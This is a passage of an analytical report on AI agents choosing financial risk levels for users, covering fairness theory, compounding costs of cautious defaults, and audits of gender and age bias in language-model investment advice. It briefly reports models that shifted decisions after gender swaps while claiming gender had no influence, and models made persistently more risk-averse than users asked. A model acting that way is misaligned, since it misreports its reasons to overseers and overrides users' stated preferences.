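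Buchak also considers assuming that a person has the average risk attitude of people of the same gender, nationality, age or social class. She is not sure this is justified, but thinks her principle can allow it to the extent that such facts amount to real knowledge of the person. She contrasts taking a risk for a friend with buying him ice cream. If you do not know his favourite flavour, you can choose chocolate just because a slight majority of men prefer it, since no flavour is the default. But to take a risk for him, you need a strong reason to think he would take it himself.

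This would make most demographic adjustments pointless. An agent that starts from the most cautious reasonable attitude would not change its setting because women, or people over 60, are more cautious on average. Group data could only make the setting bolder, for men or young people, and the differences between groups in the surveys are much too small to show what one man wants. Under the Risk Principle, Ana and Leo would therefore start at the same low setting and stay there until they said something about themselves.

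Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missing a gain is also a loss. They compare two tuberculosis tests. One misses 10 per cent of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those who do not, while the other misses 1 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. Choosing between them requires deciding which mistake does more harm. Future income that a client never receives is the same kind of loss as losing money the client already had. They add that courts are more willing to compensate people for losses than for missed gains, and that risk aversion may explain why. If so, the law's asymmetry results from risk aversion and can't be used to justify it.

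The carpool example is persuasive largely because the precaution delays the passengers by only a few minutes, while a crash could kill them. If the repair took a month and they would lose their jobs in the meantime, the driver would surely have to ask them before choosing the safe course too. American pension law also accounts for the downside of caution. *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), a document in the Federal Register, restates a duty dating from 1979 under which the people who run a plan must consider both "the risk of loss and the opportunity for gain".

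Buchak wrote about climate policy, where some of the people at risk are not yet born and cannot be consulted. A developer can ask pension savers how much risk they want to take, so the principle gives the developer a reason to start cautiously, but not to stay cautious for decades to avoid the trouble of asking. Developers may be tempted to do so anyway, because too much caution is usually the safer mistake for the company. A user who loses money is likely to complain, while a user who missed a gain may never find out.

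### What thirty years of caution costs

Suppose a cautious portfolio grows by 5 per cent a year and a riskier one by 6 per cent. Over 30 years, 10,000 becomes 43,219 in the cautious portfolio and 57,435 in the riskier one, so the cautious saver ends up with about a quarter less. In exchange, her balance swings less from year to year, and she is less likely to have to sell after a crash. For someone who saves the same amount every year instead of investing a single sum, the difference is about 16 per cent, because most of the money has less time to grow.

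The cautious portfolio may have served a woman well if she would have panicked and sold the bolder one after its first bad year. But if she would gladly have accepted the swings, she has lost 14,216 because someone else misjudged her attitude to risk.

The cost also depends on how long the guess lasts. If the second woman corrects the setting after one year, she loses about 540 by the end, compared with about 2,660 if she corrects it after five years and 5,190 after ten. Starting everybody cautiously therefore costs little in an app that asks its questions in the first week, but it can cost a great deal in a pension plan where 85 per cent of savers leave the default unchanged for six years.

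Even a saver with the most cautious attitude that Buchak thinks reasonable would not always choose the safer portfolio. Suppose the safer portfolio is certain to end at 43,219, while the bolder one has an even chance of ending above or below 57,435 by the same amount, and money again stands in for utility. With weights of five-sixths on the bad result and one-sixth on the good one, the bolder portfolio is still better as long as its bad result is above about 36,100. A developer who cites the Risk Principle to justify leaving long-term savings in cash has probably misapplied it. The comparison would change, however, for a saver who needs at least 40,000 to keep her home.

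### Equal error rates and equal chances

A critic can ask who suffers from a mistake as well as how large it is. Buchak thinks these questions are closely connected, and argued in a 2026 talk that choosing a risk for another person closely resembles distributing benefits and burdens among different people. Clatterbuck and colleagues took their worry about uneven errors from the philosopher Sune Holm. Clinton Castro, one of their report's three authors, has criticised Holm's argument elsewhere.

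Holm starts from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength" (quoted in Castro, *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*). A claim is a reason to give somebody a good because it is owed to that person, for instance because they need it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, nobody can satisfy both, and wasting the kidney to treat them equally would be absurd. A lottery gives them equal chances, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for fairness.

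Holm applies the idea to algorithms, treating equal error rates across social groups as a form of fairness. In his running example, an algorithm helps doctors decide which patients should see a specialist about an eye disease caused by diabetes. All patients with the disease have an equal claim to a referral, but no algorithm will find them all. Holm argues that if the algorithm misses the same proportion of them in each group, it gives them all the same chance of a referral, much as the lottery does.

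Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, accept for the sake of argument that people with equal claims should get equal chances, but they deny that equal error rates provide equal chances. An error rate is the proportion of a group for whom the system is wrong, and members of the group may have very different chances of being among those people. Most algorithms always give the same output for the same data. Castro and Loi imagine a website that guesses whether a visitor speaks Spanish. Once it has the visitor's data, the chance of a wrong guess is either zero or one, even if the error rate for the visitor's group is 20 per cent. A system could also have equal error rates for women and men, and for Black and white people, while giving Black women worse chances than anyone else.

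Suppose a savings default assigns portfolios to two groups of 100 people, all of whom want the one that grows by 6 per cent a year. In group A, 80 people always get that portfolio, and the other 20 always get one that grows by 5 per cent. In group B, each person has a 20 per cent chance each year of getting the 5 per cent portfolio for that year. Everyone starts with 10,000, and nobody corrects the errors for 30 years.

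| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the wrong portfolio in an average year | 20 | 20 |
| People with the wrong portfolio in all 30 years | 20 | Practically none |
| Final sums | 57,435 for 80 people and 43,219 for 20 | Between about 52,200 and 56,400 for 96 people |
| Average final sum | About 54,600 | About 54,300 |

An auditor who compared error rates would find no difference between the groups, and their average final sums are nearly equal. But 20 people in group A lose a quarter of their money, while almost nobody in group B loses as much as a tenth. Target-date funds resemble group A. They set the share of stocks by year of birth, so a fund that holds the wrong share for a worker this year will probably do so next year too.

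This does not mean that a developer should choose portfolios at random. Lotteries are for scarce goods, and a suitable portfolio is not scarce in the way a kidney is, because giving a bold saver more stocks takes nothing from a cautious one. The developer lacks information, which the saver can supply. While the developer cannot tell savers apart, equal chances may be the fairest option. Once the developer can ask them, it can satisfy each saver's claim in full, and neither equal chances nor equal error rates justify leaving the same 20 people in the wrong portfolio.

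### Whether a different gender would have changed the setting

In his later article (2024), Castro tries to keep Holm's use of Broome without treating group rates as individual chances. His counterfactual test is whether the result for this person would have been different if a characteristic irrelevant to their claim had been different. A kidney lottery that the organiser has rigged for a friend is unfair even if nobody can calculate the other patients' chances. A lottery passes the test if no loser would have won by being the organiser's friend.

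Castro adapts an example in which a law school predicts applicants' first-year grades from their test scores and college grades. One applicant, a white man of average ability and diligence, has a test score of 150 and a college average of 3.5. The model predicts a law school average of 3.8, which is above the 3.7 threshold, so the school admits him. Castro then imagines a Black woman with the same ability and diligence, whose test score and college grades are lower because of obstacles such as the fear of confirming a stereotype. The model predicts 3.5, so the school rejects her. The model doesn't use race or gender, but it still fails the test, at least if ability and diligence are all that matter to a claim to a place.

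For an agent's risk setting, the claim plausibly depends on the user's true attitude and circumstances. If Ana and Leo both have a true attitude of 7, then after one answer the agent described earlier will set her at 5.5 and him at 6.5, on average. Changing only her gender would change her setting, so the agent fails. An agent that ignored gender but copied users' existing portfolios could also fail if advisers had steered women towards safer funds.

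The result for age is more mixed. Castro allows that a protected characteristic can itself be relevant to a claim. A worker five years from retirement has a different claim from one with 35 years to go, so a fund can pass if it gives them different shares of stocks because of the time they have left. A further cut to the stock share because people in their sixties are generally timid would fail, since it would also change the portfolio of a 60-year-old who is not timid.

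Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that group statistics still have a role in fairness, because people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal results should have the same statistical prospects, whatever social group they belong to. Their example is a teacher who marks the papers of 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. Two-thirds of the A grades and two-thirds of the B grades are correct in both groups, so someone who checked only whether the grades were equally reliable would find no difference. But of the 102 Buddhists who deserved an A, only two get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who deserved one.

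Loi and colleagues think that whether error rates must be equal depends on what justifies the difference in treatment. If a saver's real attitude to risk is what justifies a bolder portfolio, women and men with the same attitude should have the same prospects of getting one. In the example of Ana and Leo, a developer can achieve this by ignoring gender, because women and men with a true attitude of 7 will then both have an average setting of 6.1 after one answer. Ignoring gender also causes the small loss of accuracy described earlier.

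Castro's test concerns individuals, which makes it both more demanding and harder to apply. No one can observe what setting Ana would have had as a man with the same attitude. A developer can at least change the gender in her profile and run the agent again, but this will not show how being a woman has affected her salary or past investments. Castro accepts that unequal error rates are still useful evidence that something may be wrong. Broome's theory also does not specify which claims people have, so a developer who thinks users are owed good returns rather than a match with their attitude could reach different conclusions from the same test.

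Castro also wants errors to be less likely for people with stronger claims. He compares this with the standard of proof in court, which is higher in criminal cases than in civil ones because an innocent person who may go to prison has more at stake than one who may have to pay damages. A saver whose whole retirement depends on one account has a stronger claim to an accurate setting than someone with three other pensions, so the developer should ask her more questions.

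He also distinguishes mistakes that could easily have gone the other way from those that could not. Suppose a law school could judge applicants by the best two of three test scores or by their parents' education, and both methods were equally accurate overall. An able applicant who failed the first test because of two bad days would probably succeed under slightly different circumstances, but an able applicant with uneducated parents would fail the second almost every time. Groups A and B differ in the same way, and a saver stuck with a default based on her group is in the second applicant's position.

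### When the same error repeats

An agent's errors about risk do the most lasting damage when they always go in the same direction. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that women on average want 4 percentage points less of their savings in stocks than men, but a developer who overestimates the gap sets their default 10 points below men's. If stocks earn 4 points a year more than bonds and men's savings grow by 6 per cent a year, women's savings would grow by 5.84 per cent a year at the level they want and by 5.6 per cent at the default.

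After 30 years, 10,000 becomes 54,890 at the level women want on average and 51,277 at the default. The gap between 54,890 and men's 57,435 is no injustice, because women would choose to give up that growth for safety. The other 3,613, nearly 7 per cent of what they would have had, is lost through the developer's mistake. This loss builds up because the bias is in the same direction every year. If the agent had instead been 6 points too low in some years and 6 points too high in others, the errors would have largely cancelled out, and the average woman would have ended up close to 54,890.

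The effect is larger when a group starts with less. Suppose a woman starts with 8,000 and a man with 10,000. If both are in the same target-date fund and earn 6 per cent a year, she has 80 per cent as much as he does after 30 years. If her savings grow by 5.6 per cent a year instead, she has 71 per cent as much. A default that ignores gender neither narrows nor widens the relative gap in wealth. An agent might make matters worse by treating her smaller balance as a sign that she cannot afford losses and cutting her stocks again. Other agents that set her insurance or chose her mortgage from the same profile could repeat the error.

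These figures are calculated from assumed returns and would change with different assumptions. Vanguard and Holden et al. show how many people accept a default and how long they keep it, and the studies of advisers show that women sometimes get worse or more expensive advice. But pension records don't include what savers wanted to hold, so they cannot show how much of anyone's final balance is due to a wrong guess about risk. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask savers about risk before they saw any default and then follow their accounts for years.

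Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that AI agents could increase inequality, but they argue for this rather than measure it, and mostly have other causes in mind. Richer people may get better agents and use them to win scarce things such as mortgages or concert tickets. Many bold agents might also push up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike, just as slow drivers in Chicago have to speed up when the traffic around them is going 20 miles an hour over the limit. Even a user whose agent had estimated her attitude perfectly could then end up taking more risk than she wanted.

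## Language models that guess risk tolerance from gender and age

A chatbot may give women or older people different advice about how much to put into stocks, even if nobody at the company that made it decided that it should. Its users have no published rule to look up, whereas savers in a target-date fund can look up how their age will affect their portfolios. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that over half of American and British adults have used language models for personal financial guidance.

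### How an unwritten default gets in

Language models learn from text that includes investment columns, fund brochures and forum posts. If these sources describe women as careful and young men as gamblers, a model can learn the association and apply it whenever a prompt mentions a woman or a young man, even if no engineer has programmed in a group average. Later training can also give the model a default risk attitude that it applies to everyone. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse, and that the added caution persisted despite prompts meant to change it.

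Users may state their gender or age, or reveal it by accident. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* describes 2,400 conversations about money with GPT-4, now an old model, in which researchers hinted at the user's gender only by naming a stereotypically male or female profession. GPT-4 gave users with stereotypically female professions less risky advice, in simpler and more patronising language. According to ISRAEL21c's *Why is ChatGPT mansplaining finances to women?*, it told these users more about retirement accounts and talking to a professional, and told users with stereotypically male professions more about cryptocurrency and peer-to-peer lending.

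Many chat services save facts about a user and add them to later prompts, so a model can also guess age and gender from past conversations. A woman who once asked for a cake recipe for her grandson's birthday could get a retired person's portfolio months later without having mentioned her age. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) tested something similar on older models, such as Llama 3. Including the user's identity in the prompt changed the answers, and some were overcautious because of the user's age. The study did not test investment advice or a real memory feature, but a saved fact reaches the model as text in the prompt, just as a stated one does.

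Defaults of this kind can fail in three ways. The model may treat men and women as more different than they are. It may keep treating them differently after they have said how much risk they want. It may also do either of these without the user's being able to tell.

### Four hundred invented investors

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether models could infer a person's risk attitude from a short biography. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, write biographies of 400 people who might ask financial questions. Half the people were men, and each of four age bands between 20 and 60 had 100 people. One biography describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and follows the stock market. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then did three tasks for each person.

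In the first task, the models classified the person as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. In the second, they played the person and divided $10 between a fund of shares in large American companies and 10-year Treasury notes. In the third, still in that role, they chose between gambles and sure sums. One gamble, for example, offered a 30 per cent chance of $200 and a 70 per cent chance of $100, and the models compared it with seven sure sums between $100 and $200.

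Liu and colleagues used the third task to estimate the parameters of prospect theory, a standard description of how people choose between gambles. One parameter is an exponent on gains. If it is above 1, each extra dollar counts for more than the last, which favours gambling. Another is a weight on losses, and a value below 1 tends to make losses count for less than gains.

| | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
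|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Labelled risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Average sum in shares | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Exponent on gains | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Weight on losses | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Age had a smaller effect on the labels. Llama labelled 54 per cent of people in their twenties risk-averse and 72 per cent of people in their fifties, and OLMo's figures were 49 and 65 per cent. In the investment task, Llama put $6.51 into shares for the youngest group and $4.31 for the oldest. The parameters from the gambles did not differ significantly by gender or age.

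Liu and colleagues judged the labels reasonable because earlier research had also found women and older people more cautious, but they compared only the direction of the differences, not their size. The gender gap in Llama's labels is too large. If 24.5 per cent of men are risk-averse and the gap between men and women is 0.2 standard deviations, about 31 per cent of women should be risk-averse, or about 42 per cent if the gap is 0.5. Llama labelled 94.5 per cent of women risk-averse, which implies a gap of about 2.3, close to the gap in height between men and women. The models also reversed the relative importance of age and gender. In the worldwide survey by Falk and colleagues, 30 years of age made about twice as much difference as gender, whereas gender changed the models' labels about four times as much as age did.

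Part of this exaggeration comes from the question. A model that has to name one type for each person may pick the likeliest, which can turn a small difference in likelihood into a large difference in labels. The biographies may also have contributed, because Liu and colleagues compared different people instead of changing the gender of the same person. If Qwen gave more of the men an interest in day trading, the labels partly reflect Qwen's stereotypes. The investment task showed smaller gaps, of 12 and 6 percentage points in the share of money in stocks.

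In the third task, Llama made equally risky choices for men and women, although it had just labelled nearly all the women risk-averse. A model's description of its users is therefore a poor predictor of the gambles it will take for them.

### A correction built on the model's own guesses

The human gender gap in Holt and Laury's lottery test is only 0.17 standard deviations, and a comparison of 200 men with 200 women would miss a gap that small more often than not. Liu and colleagues nevertheless regard the lack of a gender difference in the gambles as a failure, because it contradicts the research on people. The gender gap in the choices they wanted to correct was closer in size to the human gap than the gap in the labels they accepted.

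The correction uses those labels. For each biography, Liu and colleagues took the label from the first task and paired the person with two statements, one that suited the label and one that did not. Someone labelled risk-seeking might get a sentence about the thrill of gambling and another about preferring safe options. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the suitable statement. The training data included no real person's risk attitude. A model that had labelled 94.5 per cent of women risk-averse was in effect trained to favour risk-averse statements when speaking for almost all women.

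To test the training, they used new biographies that made each person's attitude obvious, such as those of an entrepreneur who skydives and buys cryptocurrency and an accountant who avoids speculation. After training, Llama's weight on losses fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for people who sought risk and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for people who avoided it. Both changes were in the right direction, though even 0.55 is low for someone who fears losing money. The exponent on gains barely moved, and OLMo changed little. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) also tried putting examples in the prompt, and they again report that training improved the parameters for losses.

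This test cannot show whether the training widened the gender gap, because the biographies left nothing to infer from gender. The skydiving entrepreneur and the accountant are both women, and any adviser who read their descriptions could tell them apart. If a woman's biography gave only her age and job, the model might well make more cautious choices for her after this training than before.

### Playing the part of a woman

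Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten models Holt and Laury's ten lottery choices and repeated the test 35 times for each role. The instructions told the model that it was a man, a woman, a finance minister, a highly cautious person or an adventurer who loved risk.

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner chose more cautiously when answering as women than as men. Grok-3 may have done the opposite, and the Llama models varied. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to gender and mostly chose whichever lottery paid more on average. Mazyaki and colleagues measured these gaps as distances between patterns of answers, so they cannot be compared directly with the human gap of 0.17. The researchers count sensitivity to gender as a strength, because an assistant that represents people should be able to adopt their attitudes.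 On this test, however, a model that ignores gender is not far from the human data.

Following an explicit instruction about risk matters much more, but DeepSeek-chat took more risk when Mazyaki and colleagues told it to be cautious. The smaller Llama model stayed close to the average of Holt and Laury's human participants under most instructions, so its choices looked very human but reflected almost nothing about the person it was supposed to represent.

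Role-play is also an odd test of an adviser, since a model advising a woman can ask her how much risk she wants to take. When a model is told to play "a woman" and given no other details, it has to produce what a typical woman might choose.

### Smaller gaps in newer models

Foltyn and Olsson (2026) later tested larger models as advisers. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, they gave 33 widely used models from five companies prompts that differed only in whether the investor was a "man" or a "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds. The gap persisted across companies, model generations and levels of complexity. More information about the investor narrowed it but did not remove it.

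This gap of 1.8 points is much smaller than the 12 and 6 points from the two small models. It is also smaller than the 4 points that accurate statistics could justify, in the earlier example, for an adviser who knew only a client's gender. The evidence that models exaggerate the difference between men and women therefore comes mainly from small or old models. Still, with the returns assumed earlier for pension savings, a gap of 1.8 points will leave a woman with about 2 per cent less after 30 years than a man who started with the same sum.

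Prompts written by researchers may not resemble what people type. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial advice, sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of savers who followed the answers. Simulated savers who followed the advice given to women held 3.48 percentage points less in risky assets and had $59,890 (about 4 per cent) less at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to men.

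Men had also mentioned stocks more often in their prompts, while women had more often mentioned debt and bank deposits. To separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83 per cent of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The female label lowered the recommended share of risky assets by 0.54 points, regardless of who had written the prompt. Women's wording lowered it by another 0.92 points, regardless of the label. The gap was larger among prompts in which people had stated their own gender. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern.

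The two effects should be judged differently. A woman who asks about bank deposits has told the model something about what she wants, and safer advice may suit her. The random label does not reflect anything she has said about what she wants. Choukhmane and colleagues cannot tell whether it leads the model to a reasonable inference about risk tolerance or reproduces a stereotype from the training text. A summary from Stanford's business school mentions women's longer lives as another possible justification for safer advice, but a longer life is normally a reason to hold more stocks.

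Nationality has received less attention, although it predicts people's risk attitudes better than gender does. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) varied investors' country and gender and asked older models to score the investors' appetite for risk. GPT-4o gave higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. Among women with conservative profiles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores ranged from 2.75 for Australians to 4.00 for Indonesians. The gender differences had no consistent direction. For conservative profiles, women's scores averaged slightly higher than men's with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and slightly lower with Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

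### After the client has stated a preference

A client's stated risk tolerance is better evidence of how much risk she wants than her gender is. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested whether demographic facts still affected language models' advice when risk tolerance was stated. Researchers at Bond University in Australia described 1,000 invented investors to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each. Every description gave the investor's risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income, along with details such as age, gender and ethnicity. The models chose between portfolios with 30, 60 and 90 per cent in stocks.

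Stated risk tolerance and time horizon mostly determined which portfolio the models recommended. Gender had no detectable effect in GPT or Gemini. Claude's odds of recommending a riskier portfolio were 44 per cent higher for women than for otherwise identical men, the opposite of the stereotype. These results do not rule out a small gap like the one Foltyn and Olsson found. If a model moved 6 in every 100 women to the next safer portfolio, the average difference would be 1.8 points, and the test was likely to detect only fairly large effects in GPT. Gemini was less likely to recommend the riskiest portfolio to clients who were not white. In the researchers' example of an investor on the borderline between two portfolios, where such differences are largest, the probability of that recommendation was 37 per cent if he was white and between 27 and 29 per cent if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian.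 The statistical evidence for this difference is weaker than for Claude's gender effect.

Age affected the recommendations of all three models. The same borderline investor, a 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance and a 30-year horizon, had a 17 per cent chance of getting the riskiest portfolio from Claude. Changing his age to 62 cut that by 12 percentage points. The models already had his investment horizon, so it cannot explain the cut. Having fewer working years left could explain it, since a younger man can make up losses from his salary. If the cut instead reflects a stereotype that people of 62 are timid, it overrides the risk tolerance he reported.

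*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study took 800 real American households whose members had answered the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, and changed only that answer in the prompt. When the answer changed, the models moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points. In a separate test with a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to anyone who answered 0, whatever their age. For clients who answered 10, the seven models on average recommended about 85 per cent in stocks to those under 40 and 55 per cent to those aged 60 or over. A high answer therefore counted for less from an older client, much as Ana's 7 counted for less than Leo's.

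People do not answer such questions consistently. In the American data, 41 per cent of households chose a different answer two years later. Bakshi and colleagues therefore told the models in the prompt that the answers were unreliable. Several models then gave more weight to age. With Mistral Large 4, the standard deviation in advice due to age doubled from 8 points to 16. The average share of stocks recommended to clients who had refused to take any financial risk rose from 4 per cent to 22, while the share for the boldest clients fell by 6 to 8 points.

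A developer could easily add that line in good faith, since it is true. But it would impose a new default, based on age and a generic middle portfolio, on people who had already said what they wanted. This might help someone who ticked the most cautious box by mistake, but someone who meant it would have over a fifth of her savings in investments she had refused.

Asking the client works better. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues changed 200 clients' answers by one level and had the adviser ask whether the change was deliberate. When the client said it was a mistake, the unwanted change in advice was 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 when the adviser did not ask. When the client confirmed the change, the models followed it fully. Warning the models about unreliable answers halved their response to both mistakes and real changes. Asking also requires no information about the client's group.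 The scripted clients gave perfectly clear replies, so real conversations will go less smoothly.

### Differences no single client can see

A client can't tell from one answer whether she would have received different advice as a man. Asking again with a different gender in the prompt would tell her little. Bakshi and colleagues found that repeating an identical prompt changed the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the model. She couldn't distinguish a systematic gap of 1.8 points from that variation without comparing hundreds of pairs of answers.

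Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable way to find out whether gender affected its answer. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested seven models on dilemmas in which a man and a woman proposed different decisions, then swapped their genders. The models often changed which decision they supported while reporting that gender had no influence. The dilemmas were not about investments, and when the models switched, they more often sided with the woman. But a financial advice firm using such a model could still mistakenly promise its clients equal treatment because it believed the model's reports.

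Chatbots may also treat people differently in advice outside the portfolio. University of Georgia researchers described the same household to seven chatbots, changing only the person's race and gender. According to the university's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Money in an emergency fund is not invested, so a woman could end up with less in stocks even if the chatbot recommended the same portfolio to everyone. In an Indian audit, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), the figures for investment advice were 98 per cent for women and 99 per cent for men, but those for credit and debt were 29 and 21 per cent.

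Companies can find these differences cheaply. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks. But a company will miss these differences if it tests its adviser only on a fixed set of invented clients, because that doesn't show how the advice would change if one detail about a client changed.

### Whether to match the human gap

Liu et al. and Mazyaki et al. both rate a model as better when its gender differences resemble those of humans. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, because if real men and women differ by 0.2 standard deviations, simulated ones should too. But an adviser has a different job, and a model's advice can get worse as its responses become more like those of humans.

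Suppose women average 4.8 on the 0-to-10 scale, with a variance of 4. A model that starts every woman at 4.8 will have an average squared error of 4, but it looks unrealistic because real women vary a great deal. Another model might draw each woman's setting at random from the real distribution, so that its simulated women varied as much as real ones. Its average squared error would be 8, because each woman would get some other woman's attitude.

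The human gap also varies by task and country, so a developer would first have to decide which gap to match.

The best defence of using gender is that it makes the estimate slightly more accurate. Even when a man and a woman have given the same answer, part of the difference between their estimates can be justified, as with Ana and Leo.

But that defence works only for an adviser who discounts the answers. Bakshi and colleagues found that five of their seven models responded to a client's answer almost exactly as strongly as when the prompt described such answers as very reliable. If a model treats a woman's answer as accurate, her gender adds no useful information about her risk tolerance. If it still recommends fewer stocks to her than to a man who gave the same answer, the difference can't be justified statistically as a correction for noise.

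Developers can also adjust a model's risk attitude without any demographic data. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained versions of a model on lottery choices that reflected different risk attitudes. The version with the most risk-seeking training scored highest for financial risk-taking on a separate questionnaire. A company could let clients choose among several such versions, like the five ready-made agents that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose. But the training had limited influence outside finance, so a client who picked the most risk-seeking version for her investments might find that it booked her flights as cautiously as before.

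## Agents built from a person's own answers

A developer who does not want to guess a user's risk attitude from gender or age can ask the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour a single 0-to-10 rating of willingness to take risks. In the German survey by Dohmen and colleagues, people's ratings fitted what they reported about their smoking, traffic offences, sports and jobs, and the survey answers also helped to predict how people gambled with real money in experiments. Somebody who likes to sound daring may exaggerate both the rating and the traffic offences, but the experiments avoid this problem because they recorded actual choices.

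### One question or many lotteries

Dohmen and colleagues also asked separately about risk-taking in driving, money, health, careers and sport. The ratings correlated at about 0.5, so a person's rating in one area explains about a quarter of the variation in another, far more than gender does. Even so, an agent that knew exactly how boldly somebody drives would still need to know much more about them before investing their pension.

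Economists often distrust ratings and prefer to watch people choose between lotteries. Holt and Laury reviewed such tests in 2014 and found little correlation between their results. Even the ranking of participants from most to least cautious changed with the test. In Holt and Laury's own experiments, people took fewer risks when the winnings were real, and they became more cautious as real stakes rose but not as imaginary stakes did. The stakes are also imaginary in a quiz that an agent gives a new user, so the quiz could lead the agent to take too much risk with the user's life savings.

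*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk attitude from 579,114 people. People's reports of their own risk-taking were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tasks, but different measures agreed poorly with one another.

A person's answers can be stable but still inaccurate. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) compared self-ratings with paid choices among more than 13,000 people and found only weak correlations. Many participants, especially those with lower cognitive ability, simplified the rating questions by picking the midpoint or an end of the scale.

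Lottery tests can mislead in a similar way. In Holt and Laury's list of ten choices, a risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times. Someone who clicks at random picks it five times on average, and so looks slightly risk-averse. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* attributes the reported link between cognitive ability and risk attitude to errors misread as preferences. Building agents from people's own answers can therefore also lead to unequal treatment of groups, because people confused by the questions will get an agent that suits them less well.

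A developer could adjust for this separately for each person. *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior* (Falk, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use the pattern of a person's answers to estimate how precisely they know themselves. An agent could then give more weight to the answers of people with good self-knowledge, whatever their gender. People who answered erratically would still have less influence on the agent, but because of their own answers rather than their gender.

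### Five ready-made agents

In the five-class scheme that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose, the most cautious users get to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest only one hour before. Each agent then adjusts to its user, for example by detecting that a cautious user keeps booking tight connections or by asking whether the last layover was too long. If the user's behaviour conflicts strongly with the original answer, the user moves to another class.

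People's answers to the question do not support much more precision than five classes. If first and second answers correlated at 0.5, the low end of the usual range, and formed a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 2.8, only a little over a third of users would fall in the same class both times. The later adjustments therefore matter more than the first answer.

The habit of picking an end of the scale is a particular problem here. A user who taps 10 because it is the easiest answer will arrive at the airport only an hour before a flight to Tokyo. The agent could prevent this by stating the consequence and asking the user to confirm it, since a user who is unsure what a 10 means can still judge whether an hour is enough.

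Clatterbuck and colleagues want each agent to keep what it learns within one domain, so that a user's boldness with shares does not affect decisions about health. The differing results of Holt and Laury's tests support this, but complete separation wastes information. If ratings in two domains correlate at 0.5, a year of someone's investment decisions is probably better evidence of the insurance they want than their gender is. An agent new to a domain could start from what it has learned about the user in other domains, as long as evidence from the new domain quickly overrode those starting assumptions.

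### Two hours of interview

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to capture much more of a person by having an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and followed up on their answers. The participants then completed surveys and played economic games for money, and did both again two weeks later. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a person has said and predicts their answers to questions withheld from it. The main test used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

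| Information used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (the most common answer for everybody) | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Agents given demographic facts predicted people's answers about one point more accurately than assuming everybody gave the most common answer, and agents given the person's interview did ten points better than that baseline. An earlier version of the study became known for reporting that its agents predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again. On that measure, assuming everybody gave the most common answer would score about 75 per cent.

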